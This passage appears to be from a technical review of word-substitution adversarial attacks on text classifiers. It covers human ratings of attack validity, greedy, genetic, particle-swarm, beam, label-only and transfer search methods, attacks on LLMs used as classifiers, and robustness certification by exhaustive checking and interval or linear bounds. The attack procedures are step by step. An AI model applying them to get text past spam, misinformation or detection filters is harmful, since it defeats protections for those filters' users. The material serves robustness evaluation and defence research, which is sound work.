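Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate single word replacements, each shown in a short stretch of text, on a scale from 1 to 7. The workers rated 100 replacements from each of the four attacks. In a trial run of a companion task that showed only word pairs, many workers agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added a warning and test questions. The share of in-context replacements that scored above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

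The team then estimated how many attacks were valid, meaning that every replacement was acceptable. If a share *q* of single replacements is acceptable and an attack changes *i* words, the estimate is $q^i$. For TextFooler this is 24% with one change, about 6% with two and just over 1% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, the team estimated that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks were valid.

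The formula treats replacements as independent. Hauser's team argue that this makes the estimate generous, since raters are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. The estimate could also be too harsh, because if bad replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts are free of them than the formula predicts.

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read reviews of at most 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks to fool a classifier. Participants labelled each review positive or negative, judged whether a computer had altered it, and rated from 1 to 4 how well it preserved the original meaning.

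| Attack | Candidates | Correct label (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |
| IGA | Counter-fitted embedding | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Counter-fitted embedding | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embedding | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted embedding | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
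| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |

Overall, participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts the correct label. Dyrmishi's team conclude that people would put 28% of them in a different class from the original. But people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. The source of the candidate words seems to matter a great deal. Texts altered by the four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings were statistically indistinguishable from the originals on this measure, while readers' accuracy was close to chance for two of the three attacks based on masked language models.

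About 4% of TextFooler's attacks were valid in one study, while 86% of its texts were labelled correctly in another. These results are compatible because a reader can deny that "fine" means the same as "superb" and still call the review positive. An adversarial example requires only that the correct label stays the same. For sentiment, the relevant test is therefore whether the label is preserved, and Hauser's 4% figure greatly understates how many of TextFooler's successes expose real errors.

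For other tasks, the two questions are nearly the same. In fact-checking, changing one name or number can make a true claim false. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a masked language model and can also delete words. It succeeded more than 99% of the time. Human judges found that, in a sample of its fact-checking texts, 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Almost all of these texts targeted one classifier. On that classifier, the attack had an automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1, the highest of the four attacks compared.

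The judging was part of a contest that Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. Of the 680 judged texts in the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, 47% preserved the meaning, so BeamAttack's result was unusually poor.

Language models can now do some of this judging. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of texts meant the same. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the two humans agreed with each other at 0.63. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), however, model judges rejected half of the edits that humans had labeled correct, partly because of clumsy wording, which the labels did not cover. Lists built with judges this strict would contain fewer bad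 words, but a certificate based on them would also leave out many legitimate rewordings.

### When odd wording still counts

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from what real attackers want, so an attack can matter even if the result reads badly. A spammer, for example, wants the message to get past the filter and may not care whether it reads well.

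Two examples from Morris and colleagues, both produced by TextFooler-style attacks, show that an odd substitution may or may not expose a mistake by the classifier. In the first, a review says "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT labels this negative, but changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive. The new sentence is slightly odd but just as negative, so the classifier has made a real mistake. In the second, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" becomes a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the label changes from positive to negative. Most readers would change it too. The evaluator therefore has to ask what the correct label of the new text is, because oddness alone doesn't show whether the classifier is wrong.

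For some tasks, that label hardly depends on meaning. Detectors of machine-written text should still flag a text after someone swaps in clumsy synonyms, because a machine still wrote most of it. In the contest described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the two best detectors caught 97.7% of machine-written texts across the whole dataset of altered texts. Synonym replacement was among the hardest alterations, with a detection rate of 61.3%, even though the contestants had the code that produced it.

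Odd wording can also reveal what a classifier relies on. Hauser's team found that the words TextFooler replaced in news texts appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared 18 times. The original word was most typical of the correct topic in 67% of cases, and the replacement in 25%. BERT apparently relied on associations between single words and topics, which could also cause it to misclassify an unusual but well-written text.

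*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) raises a different objection, that ordinary spammers and social-media users can't carry out synonym attacks because they would need knowledge of the model or unlimited access to its predictions. This is a good reason to rank other threats higher when a filter hides its scores and limits queries, but a weaker one when anyone can test messages against the filter as often as they like.

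An adversarial example remains valid when substitutes are added to the list, and a certificate remains valid when they are removed, so the choice of list should depend on the claim. To show that a classifier is fragile, an evaluator should use a short list of substitutes that few people would dispute. For a guarantee, a longer list is better, but it must leave out words that change the correct label. If the list included "poor" as a substitute for "superb", a classifier could be certified only if it ignored the difference between them.

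## Searching for an adversarial example

An attack has a goal, a space of candidate texts and a search method. The goal is usually to make the classifier give any wrong label, but it can be narrower. When Alzantot's team attacked sentence pairs, they had to change the label from "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse, and a change to "neither" did not count. The substitution sets, the filters and the budget determine the space, and the search method determines which texts to try and in what order.

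Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complained in *Searching for a Search Method* that papers with a new search method often changed the search space as well. Readers then couldn't tell whether a higher success rate came from a better search or from looser rules about which substitutions were allowed.

Most search methods favour replacements that lower the classifier's score for the correct label. Each text the attack submits to the classifier counts as one query.

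### Greedy search by word importance

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, changes one word at a time:

1. Delete each word in turn, run the classifier on what remains, and record how far the score of the correct label falls. Sort the words by this drop and remove very common ones such as "the".
2. Take the first word on the list, filter its candidates, and run the classifier once with each remaining candidate in place.
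3. If any candidate flips the label, stop. If several do, return the text most similar to the original.
4. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the score most, provided that one does, and move to the next word. If the list runs out, report failure.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. Against BERT, Jin's team needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for IMDB reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

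The weak point is the ranking. Deleting a word shows how much the classifier relies on it, but even an important word may have only synonyms that barely change the score. Suppose that deletions in the toy review rank "gripping" first, "moving" second and "superb" third. The search replaces "gripping" with "absorbing", which lowers the score to +0.5, then "moving" with "touching" (+0.1), and finally "superb" with "fine" (−0.6), which flips the label. With a budget of two replacements, the search stops at +0.1 and reports failure. Replacing only "gripping" and "superb" would have flipped the label within that budget, but the search never goes back to undo "touching".

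Plain greedy search skips the ranking and tries every substitute at every position, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. In the toy review, it picks "fine" after six queries and "absorbing" after four more, so it succeeds within the budget after ten queries, as many as the ranked search uses just for deletions.

On long texts the ranking saves many queries, because plain greedy search rescans the whole text for every replacement. Yoo's team compared the two on Yelp reviews, with BERT as the classifier and substitutes from WordNet. Plain greedy search succeeded on 63.2% of the reviews and needed 1,480 queries per success, while ranking by deletion succeeded on 54.3% and needed 238.

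### Population search

A population search works on many versions of the text at once and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with 60 versions and at most 20 rounds, called generations.

The program starts with 60 versions of the original text, each with one word replaced. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and uses the candidate replacement that most raises the score of the wrong label. If the classifier now gives the highest-scoring version that label, the search ends. Otherwise the program keeps that version unchanged and creates 59 "children" to replace the others. For each child, it draws two parents at random, favouring those with high scores, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability. It then replaces one more word in the child. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language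 Processing* (2021) describes another variant, in which the program cuts both parents at some point and joins a piece of each.

Suppose one version of the toy review contains "fine" and another contains "absorbing". A child of the two has a one in four chance of inheriting both words, which would bring the score to −0.2. If one parent has a useless replacement, a child can instead inherit the original word from the other parent, so the search can drop a bad choice.

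On IMDB reviews shortened to 100 words, the genetic algorithm succeeded 97% of the time. When Alzantot's team applied the same replacement step greedily to a single copy of each review, it succeeded 52% of the time. Part of the difference came from the 20% cap on changed words, because a search that went over the cap counted as a failure.

Particle-swarm search also uses a population, but it moves the members towards good texts instead of combining them to make new ones. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) adapted it to word substitutions in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Each of 60 particles is a version of the text that starts with one random replacement. The program records the best version each particle has reached and the best that any particle has reached. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the overall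 best. For each word, the program updates a number called the velocity, which sets the probability of copying that word.

Over the run, the probability of moving towards the particle's own best version falls from 80% to 20%, while the probability of moving towards the overall best rises from 20% to 80%. The particles therefore spread out at first and gather later. After each move, the program may also make a random replacement, with probability

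$$P = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\,\frac{\|X' - X\|_0}{n}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of words in the text. A version of the toy review with two changed words gets another random replacement 60% of the time. Once half the words have changed, the random replacements stop.

### Keeping the best K texts

Beam search keeps the best *K* texts at each step, and plain greedy search is the special case *K* = 1. Yang and colleagues designed a version that also looks ahead to choose the next position, and called it pseudo-dynamic programming:

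1. Start with a set that contains only the original text.
2. Keep the *K* texts in the set with the lowest scores for the correct label, and discard the rest.
3. For each position not yet used, draw some of the kept texts at random, favouring those with low scores, and try every substitute there. Choose the position where one of these trials gives the lowest score.
4. Combine every kept text with every word in that position's substitution set. Because the set includes the original word, some texts pass through this step unchanged.
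5. If any of the new texts gets a wrong label and stays within the cap on changed words, return the best one and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, and report failure when no positions remain.

In the toy review, let *K* be 2. Replacing "superb" can lower the score to +0.3, "gripping" to +0.5 and "moving" to +0.6, so the search starts with "superb". Of the three resulting texts, it keeps the ones with "fine" (+0.3) and "excellent" (+0.8). It then looks ahead again and chooses to replace "gripping". The text with both "fine" and "absorbing" flips the label after two steps.

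After *t* steps no text has more than *t* replacements, so stopping at the first flip tends to produce adversarial examples with few changes. Keeping every text at every step would guarantee finding the best adversarial example, but the number of texts would grow exponentially. Discarding some makes the search fast enough to use but removes the guarantee, hence the "pseudo" in its name.

### Three attacks with the same candidates

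Yang's team compared their method with TextFooler and Zang's particle swarm attack. All three attacks used the same candidate substitutes, at most five per position, and could change at most 25% of the words. The team took the candidates from HowNet and filtered them by word similarity. The table gives the success rates against BERT, with the average share of words changed in brackets. Each average covers only the texts on which that attack succeeded.

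| Texts | TextFooler | Particle swarm | Beam method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 71.4% (8.47%) | 87.1% (4.31%) | 89.9% (2.87%) |
| Short film reviews | 33.8% (13.96%) | 60.7% (12.10%) | 65.0% (11.80%) |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 63.6% (15.83%) | 58.7% (16.10%) | 84.5% (15.09%) |

BERT appears to withstand these substitutions on 29% of IMDB reviews when tested with TextFooler alone, but the beam method shows that the true figure is at most about 10%. The success rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

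The choice of attack also affects comparisons between models. On the short film reviews, TextFooler fooled the BiLSTM 55.0% of the time and BERT 33.8%, a gap of 21 points. The beam method fooled the BiLSTM 74.4% of the time and BERT 65.0%, a gap of only 9 points. So more than half of BERT's apparent advantage came from examples that TextFooler failed to find. The ranking of attacks also varies by dataset, as the particle swarm beat TextFooler on both kinds of review but lost to it on SNLI.

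The comparison did not control for the number of queries, which varies greatly between search methods. In Yoo's benchmark, particle swarm needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as a beam search with *K* = 8, leaving out one extreme case, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm used more queries than that beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking words by importance for longer ones.

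The choice of candidate substitutions can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of search method. For BERT on Yelp reviews, ranking words by deletion succeeded 33.7% of the time with candidates from a counter-fitted embedding, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. With the embedding candidates, all ten search methods in the benchmark had success rates between 29.9% and 47.2%.

Recent papers still change the search method and the search space at the same time. The genetic attack of Singh and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while two older attacks, BAE and A2T, cut it to 36.5% and 59.8%. But the genetic attack used 133 queries per text, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T, and it had looser filters and changed more words. The result shows that BERT is vulnerable in this larger search space, but not that genetic search is the better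 method.

### Scores, labels or neither

The attacks described so far need the classifier's scores. An attacker with full access to the model can also compute gradients, which indicate how sensitive the output is to each word. Ranking words by gradient takes fewer queries, but in 12 of Yoo's 15 comparisons, ranking them by the effect of deleting or masking them led to a success rate at least as high.

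Many online services return only a label. For the toy review, such a service would return "positive" before and after the change from "superb" to "fine", so the attacker wouldn't learn that the score had dropped from +1.0 to +0.3. Label-only attacks therefore usually replace words at random until the label flips, and then move the text closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. In the toy review, random substitutes for all three words flip the label with a probability of 3/8.

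*LBA* (Guo, Zhong et al., 2026) improved the second stage. Earlier label-only attacks chose a substitute for one position at a time and didn't revisit it. LBA keeps proposing new substitutes at any of the changed positions. It rates each proposal by its similarity to the original, its fluency, and how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. It queries the classifier only with proposals that pass a partly random test based on this rating.

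With a limit of 50 queries against BERT on short film reviews, LBA changed 14.0% of the words on average, while an older label-only attack changed 31.0%. Both had a success rate of 90.7% because Guo's team gave all the label-only attacks the same random starting method, so the rate is not a measure of which attack has the better second stage. The success rate also includes texts whose meaning changed. With a limit of 100 queries, volunteers gave LBA's altered reviews the original label only 70.4% of the time.

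A transfer attack needs almost no access to the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples for other models, called surrogates, and hopes that they also fool the target. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four surrogates and weights them in several ways to get a varied collection of texts. For each text, the search first exceeds the limit on distance from the original, then undoes the least useful replacements until the text is back within the limit. The failed search in the toy review would succeed with the same method, by making its third replacement and then restoring "moving".

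From this collection, SEP-Attack selects texts that still fool the surrogates on average after small changes, because such texts are more likely to transfer. It then tries ten of them on the target. With BERT as the target, it succeeded on 99.1% of IMDB reviews. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, it also changed the labels of 75.3% on Google's commercial service and 64.1% on Alibaba's. Hiding the scores and limiting queries is therefore a weak defence if attackers can train or download similar models.

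### How query limits change the result

In the same comparison, Liu's team limited TextFooler to 100 queries per text, and it succeeded on only 7.1% of the IMDB reviews. An average review has about 215 words, so ranking them takes about 215 queries, and the search usually runs out before it has tried a single substitute. Other evaluations of TextFooler on BERT and IMDB reviews gave very different results:

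| Evaluation | Setting that stands out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 queries | 7.1% |
| Morris and colleagues | Stricter similarity thresholds and a grammar checker | 13.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | 400 queries | 40.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 700 queries | 66.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Five candidates per position, 25% cap | 71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 queries | 75.0% |
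| Jin and colleagues | Original settings | 85.0% |

The teams used their own test samples and sometimes different copies of BERT, so small differences mean little. But a range from 7% to 85% must come mostly from the settings.

A query limit makes sense when it matches a real one, for example on a service that blocks users after 100 similar messages. The result then applies to attackers who use the same method under that limit. An evaluator who wants to know whether an adversarial example exists has no reason to stop at 100 queries, except to save computation.

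More efficient searches need fewer queries. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) first find the most influential sentence by deleting whole sentences, then look for the most influential words in it. On IMDB reviews, this lowered the average number of queries for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 425 to 362, with almost the same success rate.

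### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can work as a classifier if the user asks it for a label. Belde and colleagues used Llama 3 this way and attacked it with synonyms from WordNet. It labelled 92% of the IMDB reviews correctly, and a greedy attack flipped 98% of those labels with an average of 430 queries. The attack could change any number of words, but successful attacks changed only about 7% of them. Splitting the review into sentences did not reduce the number of queries here.

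The 2026 attacks also work on such models. On Yelp reviews that the models had labelled correctly, Guo's and Liu's teams reported these success rates:

| Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | Label-only, 200 queries | 63.1% |
| Vicuna (7B) | Label-only, 200 queries | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Label-only, 200 queries | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Transfer, 10 queries | 65.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | Transfer, 10 queries | 72.9% |
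| GPT-3.5 | Transfer, 10 queries | 64.4% |

The rows with different attacks are not comparable, and even the label-only rows differ in how many words the attack had to change. LBA changed 22.3% of the words to fool GPT-4o mini, compared with 12.9% for LLaMA 2. The transfer attack was much less successful on news texts, at 32% to 42%. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures are poor evidence about the strongest current models.

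Language models may not give a score for each label, but an attacker can prompt them for a confidence level instead. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to use these responses. A language model's answers can also vary between runs. Guo's team, for example, ran two of their models at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves a little randomness. A label that flips once may flip back on the next try, so the evaluator should submit both the original and the altered text several times before counting a success.

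### Signs of a weak attack

Several patterns in the results suggest that an attack failed because its search was weak:

- The success rate is still rising at the query limit. On short film reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT 13.7% of the time with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. The evaluator should raise the limit until the curve levels off.
- A label-only attack beats a score-based one in the same space with the same number of queries. An attacker who sees the scores can always ignore them, so extra information should never hurt. In Guo's tests, 50 queries were enough for the label-only attacks to succeed 90.7% of the time, although TextFooler's stricter filters may explain part of that gap.
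- Replacing words in random order works about as well as following the ranking. For BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, Yoo's team got 53.9% with random order and 54.3% with deletion. A ranking that adds so little is a reason to try beam search, which reached 67.3%.
- The success rate falls when the budget grows, although a larger budget can only add vulnerable texts.
- Repeated runs flip different texts. Each run is then missing adversarial examples that another run finds.

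Restarts help with the last problem. The evaluator runs the attack several times and counts a text as vulnerable if any run succeeds. In the toy review with a budget of two, a greedy search that visits the words in random order fails only if "superb" comes last, which has a probability of 1/3. The probability that five independent runs all fail is 1/243, or about 0.4%. Restarting TextFooler or beam search helps only if the evaluator varies the order or the starting text, because otherwise they make the same choices every time.

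Restarts can't help if a method has no way of reaching the adversarial example, so it also helps to run several different attacks in the same space. Only texts that survive all of them should count as surviving. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a library that includes ranked greedy search, beam search, genetic algorithms and particle swarms, and lets an evaluator switch between them without changing the candidates or filters.

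Exhaustive search is a better check for short texts and small budgets. Yang's team also ran its search on SNLI, where the altered sentences average eight words. With a budget of two words, the search found adversarial examples for 88.0% of the texts BERT had to classify. With the 25% cap, which also allows two changes in an eight-word sentence, TextFooler had found them for 63.6% and the beam method for 84.5%. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that TextFooler missed about a quarter of the vulnerable texts and the beam method only a few.

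An evaluator can run the same test on a small sample of short texts before relying on an attack for the rest. The result may be too optimistic for long texts, where a search covers a smaller part of a much larger space. Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for long texts. For IMDB reviews that turned out to be robust, checking all combinations of up to three replacements took an average of nearly two hours per review.

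## Proving that no substitution changes the label

A failed attack doesn't prove that no substitution changes the label, however many search methods the evaluator tries. For short texts and small budgets, exhaustive search can determine whether any substitution does, by running the classifier on every text within the budget. If all the texts keep the correct label, the list of texts is a proof that anyone with the classifier can check by running it on them again.

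### Checking every text

Yang and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for any fixed budget *r*. The proof counts the texts. Let *m* be the number of replaceable words and *v* the size of the largest substitution set. We can make every text within the budget by picking *r* positions and then one word from the set at each of them, because picking the original word leaves a position unchanged. So

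$$|\Omega_r(X)| \le \binom{m}{r} v^r \le (mv)^r$$

With *r* fixed, the right-hand side is a polynomial in *m* and *v*. One run of the classifier also takes polynomial time, so the product of the two is polynomial.

This bound counts some texts more than once. If every replaceable word has exactly *s* substitutes, the exact number is

$$|\Omega_r(X)| = \sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{m}{k} s^k$$

For a text with 20 replaceable words and 5 substitutes each, that gives:

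| Budget | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 4,851 |
| 3 | 147,351 |
| 4 | 3,175,476 |
| 20 (no limit) | about 3.7 million billion |

A polynomial-time check can still be slow. With a budget of 4, going from 20 replaceable words to 40 multiplies the number of texts to check by 18, to about 58 million. The theorem also requires the budget to stay fixed as texts get longer. Many attacks instead cap the changes at a percentage of the words, such as 25%, which makes the number of texts grow exponentially with length.

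The exhaustive search program that Yang's team wrote can start with the most sensitive positions if it has access to the model's gradients. This saves time only on vulnerable texts, since a certificate requires the program to check the whole space. The results on IMDB reviews were:

| Budget | BERT, certified | Seconds per certified review | BiLSTM, certified | Seconds per certified review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
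| 1 | 87.34% | 3.1 | 84.41% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 74.09% | 247 | 68.01% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 61.52% | 6,448 | 54.50% | 953 |

The team reports using 200 texts per setting, but five of these six percentages don't correspond to a whole number out of 200, so the real counts must have been different. That would matter if the missing reviews were the longest ones. The team left out budget 4 on IMDB because it took too long.

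On the SNLI sentence pairs at budget 4, the program certified 6.42% of the texts for BERT, taking an average of 0.04 seconds each. Finding an adversarial example in the others took an average of 3.17 seconds. The program must have had very few texts to try if it checked a whole space that fast. The certified texts therefore probably had hardly any replaceable words, so their certificates are weak evidence that BERT handles synonyms well.

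Checking every version of a text takes little computation when the texts are short and the synonym lists are strict. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) took synonyms from a paraphrase database and required each to have the same part of speech as the word it replaced. Their test set consisted of single sentences from film reviews, and no sentence had more than 5,136 versions within three replacements. They also studied typos, where a letter may be replaced by a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Far more letters than words can change, and with three typos the largest set had 1,436,026 versions.

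### Bounding the scores layer by layer

In 2019, Huang's team and Jia's team both adapted interval bound propagation from image classification to text. The method covers every version of a text at once by computing lower and upper bounds for each number in the network, instead of a single value.

The calculation starts with the word vectors. At each position, the program looks at the vectors of all the words in the substitution set and records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed word. Most layers of a network then compute weighted sums of the form $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest possible value of *z* is

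$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i \ge 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the highest. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $2x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 2. A ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so after it the range is 0 to 2. The program passes the ranges from layer to layer in this way until it reaches the label scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed text can change the label. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the classifier twice.

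The certificate is valid because no allowed text can fall outside the ranges. But the ranges can be much too wide, and then the method fails to certify texts whose label no allowed substitution can change.

One reason the method can fail to certify a text whose label never changes is that the box contains points that are not words. Suppose a position allows two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier calls the text positive when $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is above 0. Both words score +0.5, so the label is positive either way. But the smallest box around the two vectors also contains (0, 0), which scores −0.5. The lower bound is therefore −0.5, and the method can't certify the text, although checking the only two possible texts directly would.

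The other cause is that the intervals don't capture how the numbers in a layer depend on each other. If two units both equal *x*, and *x* lies between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other always gives 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow with the number of layers.

Boxes also work poorly for small budgets, because a box around the whole text lets every word change at once, even if the attacker may replace only one. Huang and colleagues therefore start from a different shape. For a budget of 1, it is the smallest convex region that contains the vectors of the original text and of every version with one replacement. In the example with two words, this region is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Every point on the line scores +0.5, so the method now certifies the text.

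For a larger budget *r*, they stretch the region. If $x$ represents the original text and $p$ a version with one replacement, the new corner is

$$x + r\,(p - x)$$

The region spanned by the stretched corners contains every text within the budget. With a budget of 2, for example, a text with two replacements lies halfway between two stretched corners, because each corner doubles the change from one replacement and averaging the corners halves it again. The network's first layer computes weighted sums and then applies a function that never decreases, so each unit reaches its minimum and maximum at the corners. The program runs each corner through that layer, records the minimum and maximum for every unit, and uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

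The stretched region is still too large. The toy review without "fine" has a radius of 2, and at budget 2 the lowest score of any real text is +0.1. But the corner for "absorbing" moves that word twice as far as it can really go, as if the attacker had used both replacements on it, so it scores 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Because this score is not above 0, there is no certificate. The box lets all three words change, which gives a slightly worse score of −0.1.

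### Training a network that is easy to certify

Interval bounds are usually too wide to certify a network that was trained in the normal way. Huang's team got around this by including the bounds in the training. At each step they computed the worst combination of scores that the intervals allow, with the correct label at its lowest and all the other labels at their highest. They then minimized

$$L = \kappa L_{\text{normal}} + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{worst}}$$

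where $L_{\text{normal}}$ measures the error on the original text and $L_{\text{worst}}$ the error on the worst combination. The weight $\kappa$ started at 1 and fell steadily to 0.25, so the network first learned the task and then learned to keep its intervals narrow.

They compared this with three other kinds of training, including data augmentation, which adds randomly altered texts, and adversarial training, which adds texts altered by an attack (here the gradient-based HotFlip). The table gives percentages of the test sentences, allowing up to three replaced words or three typos. The "exact" columns come from exhaustive checking.

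| Training | Words: unaltered | Words: under HotFlip | Words: exact | Typos: unaltered | Typos: under HotFlip | Typos: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The typo results are the best argument for verification in this literature. After adversarial training, the network withstood HotFlip's typo attack on 74.9% of the sentences, but almost two thirds of these had an adversarial example that HotFlip missed. Training with interval bounds nearly tripled the share of sentences on which the network was really robust, but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by about 5 points.

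The case is weaker for words. HotFlip's figures were within about two points of the exact ones because the substitution spaces are small. Interval training gained 1.9 points of exact robustness and lost 3.3 points of accuracy compared with adversarial training. HotFlip still missed some examples, including one that described a film as the kind of romp "that hollywood too rarely provides", where changing "provides" to "gives" turned the label from positive to negative.

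Huang's team also repeated the word experiment with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. The substitution sets stayed the same, but the regions around them shrank, and the number of sentences the team could certify with intervals rose by up to 33.2%. The networks in all these tests had only a few layers, and the team expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

### Certified, counterexample or unknown

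A verification program can answer "certified", "counterexample" (with an adversarial example as evidence) or "unknown". Which answers are possible depends on the method:

| Method | Certified | Counterexample | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Yes | Whenever the search fails |
| Complete verifier, such as exhaustive checking | Yes | Yes | Only if it runs out of time |
| Incomplete verifier, such as interval bounds | Yes | No | Whenever the bounds are too wide |

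Complete verifiers also include solvers, such as the one Katz's team built for ReLU networks, that split the problem into cases until each is easy to solve. They are exact but slow, and nobody has made them work on large language models. Incomplete verifiers give up exactness for speed.

When the lower bound on the margin is below zero, the result is unknown. Either the program's region contains a point with a different label, or its arithmetic is too imprecise to rule one out. Neither case provides a counterexample, which would be an actual text whose label changes after allowed substitutions. An evaluator who counts every uncertified text as vulnerable therefore makes the classifier look worse than it is.

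It therefore makes sense to run attacks first, apply interval bounds to the texts that survive, and exhaustively check the remaining ones if their spaces are small enough. Suppose the attacks flip the label on 30 out of 100 correctly labelled texts and the bounds certify 50. The other 20 are unknown, so the classifier is robust on between 50 and 70 of the texts. Better attacks might flip some of those 20 and tighter bounds might certify others, which would narrow the range.

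### Linear bounds for transformers

BERT and today's large language models are transformers, which are harder to bound because they multiply together numbers that each depend on the input text. In a step called self-attention, the network computes two lists of numbers for each word, a query and a key. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to determine how much the second word should influence the first. If the attacker changes the text, both the query and the key can change.

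Shi and colleagues published a method for this in 2020, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026; not the Liu of SEP-Attack) refines it. Both use linear relaxation, which replaces the fixed lower and upper limits of interval arithmetic with linear functions of the input. In the example of two units that both equal *x*, each unit's lower and upper bounds are *x* itself, so the difference correctly comes out as 0.

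Anything that isn't linear needs a linear function above it and another below it. For a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, any line $\alpha x$ with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the true output. For the product of a query number *q* and a key number *k*, there are two natural upper bounds. If *q* lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and *k* between $k_L$ and $k_U$, then

$$qk \le k_U\,q + q_L\,k - q_L k_U$$

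$$qk \le k_L\,q + q_U\,k - q_U k_L$$

The first formula holds because $q - q_L$ and $k_U - k$ can't be negative, so $(q - q_L)(k_U - k) \ge 0$, and multiplying this out gives the inequality. The second follows in the same way from $(q_U - q)(k - k_L) \ge 0$. When $q$ and $k$ both range from 0 to 1, the bounds simplify to $qk \le q$ and $qk \le k$. For $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$, the product is 0.09 and the bounds are 0.9 and 0.1, so the second is much closer. For $q = 0.1$ and $k = 0.9$, the first is much closer.

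Shi's method always uses the bound that simplifies to *q* here. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result has a crease where the two planes meet. Carrying all the creases through the later layers would make the running time grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average instead, which has no crease:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{first bound} + \alpha \times \text{second bound}$$

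This is a valid upper bound for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the lower bounds work the same way. The bound comes from writing the minimum of the two planes as the first plane minus a ReLU, so earlier research on the best slope for a ReLU also applies.

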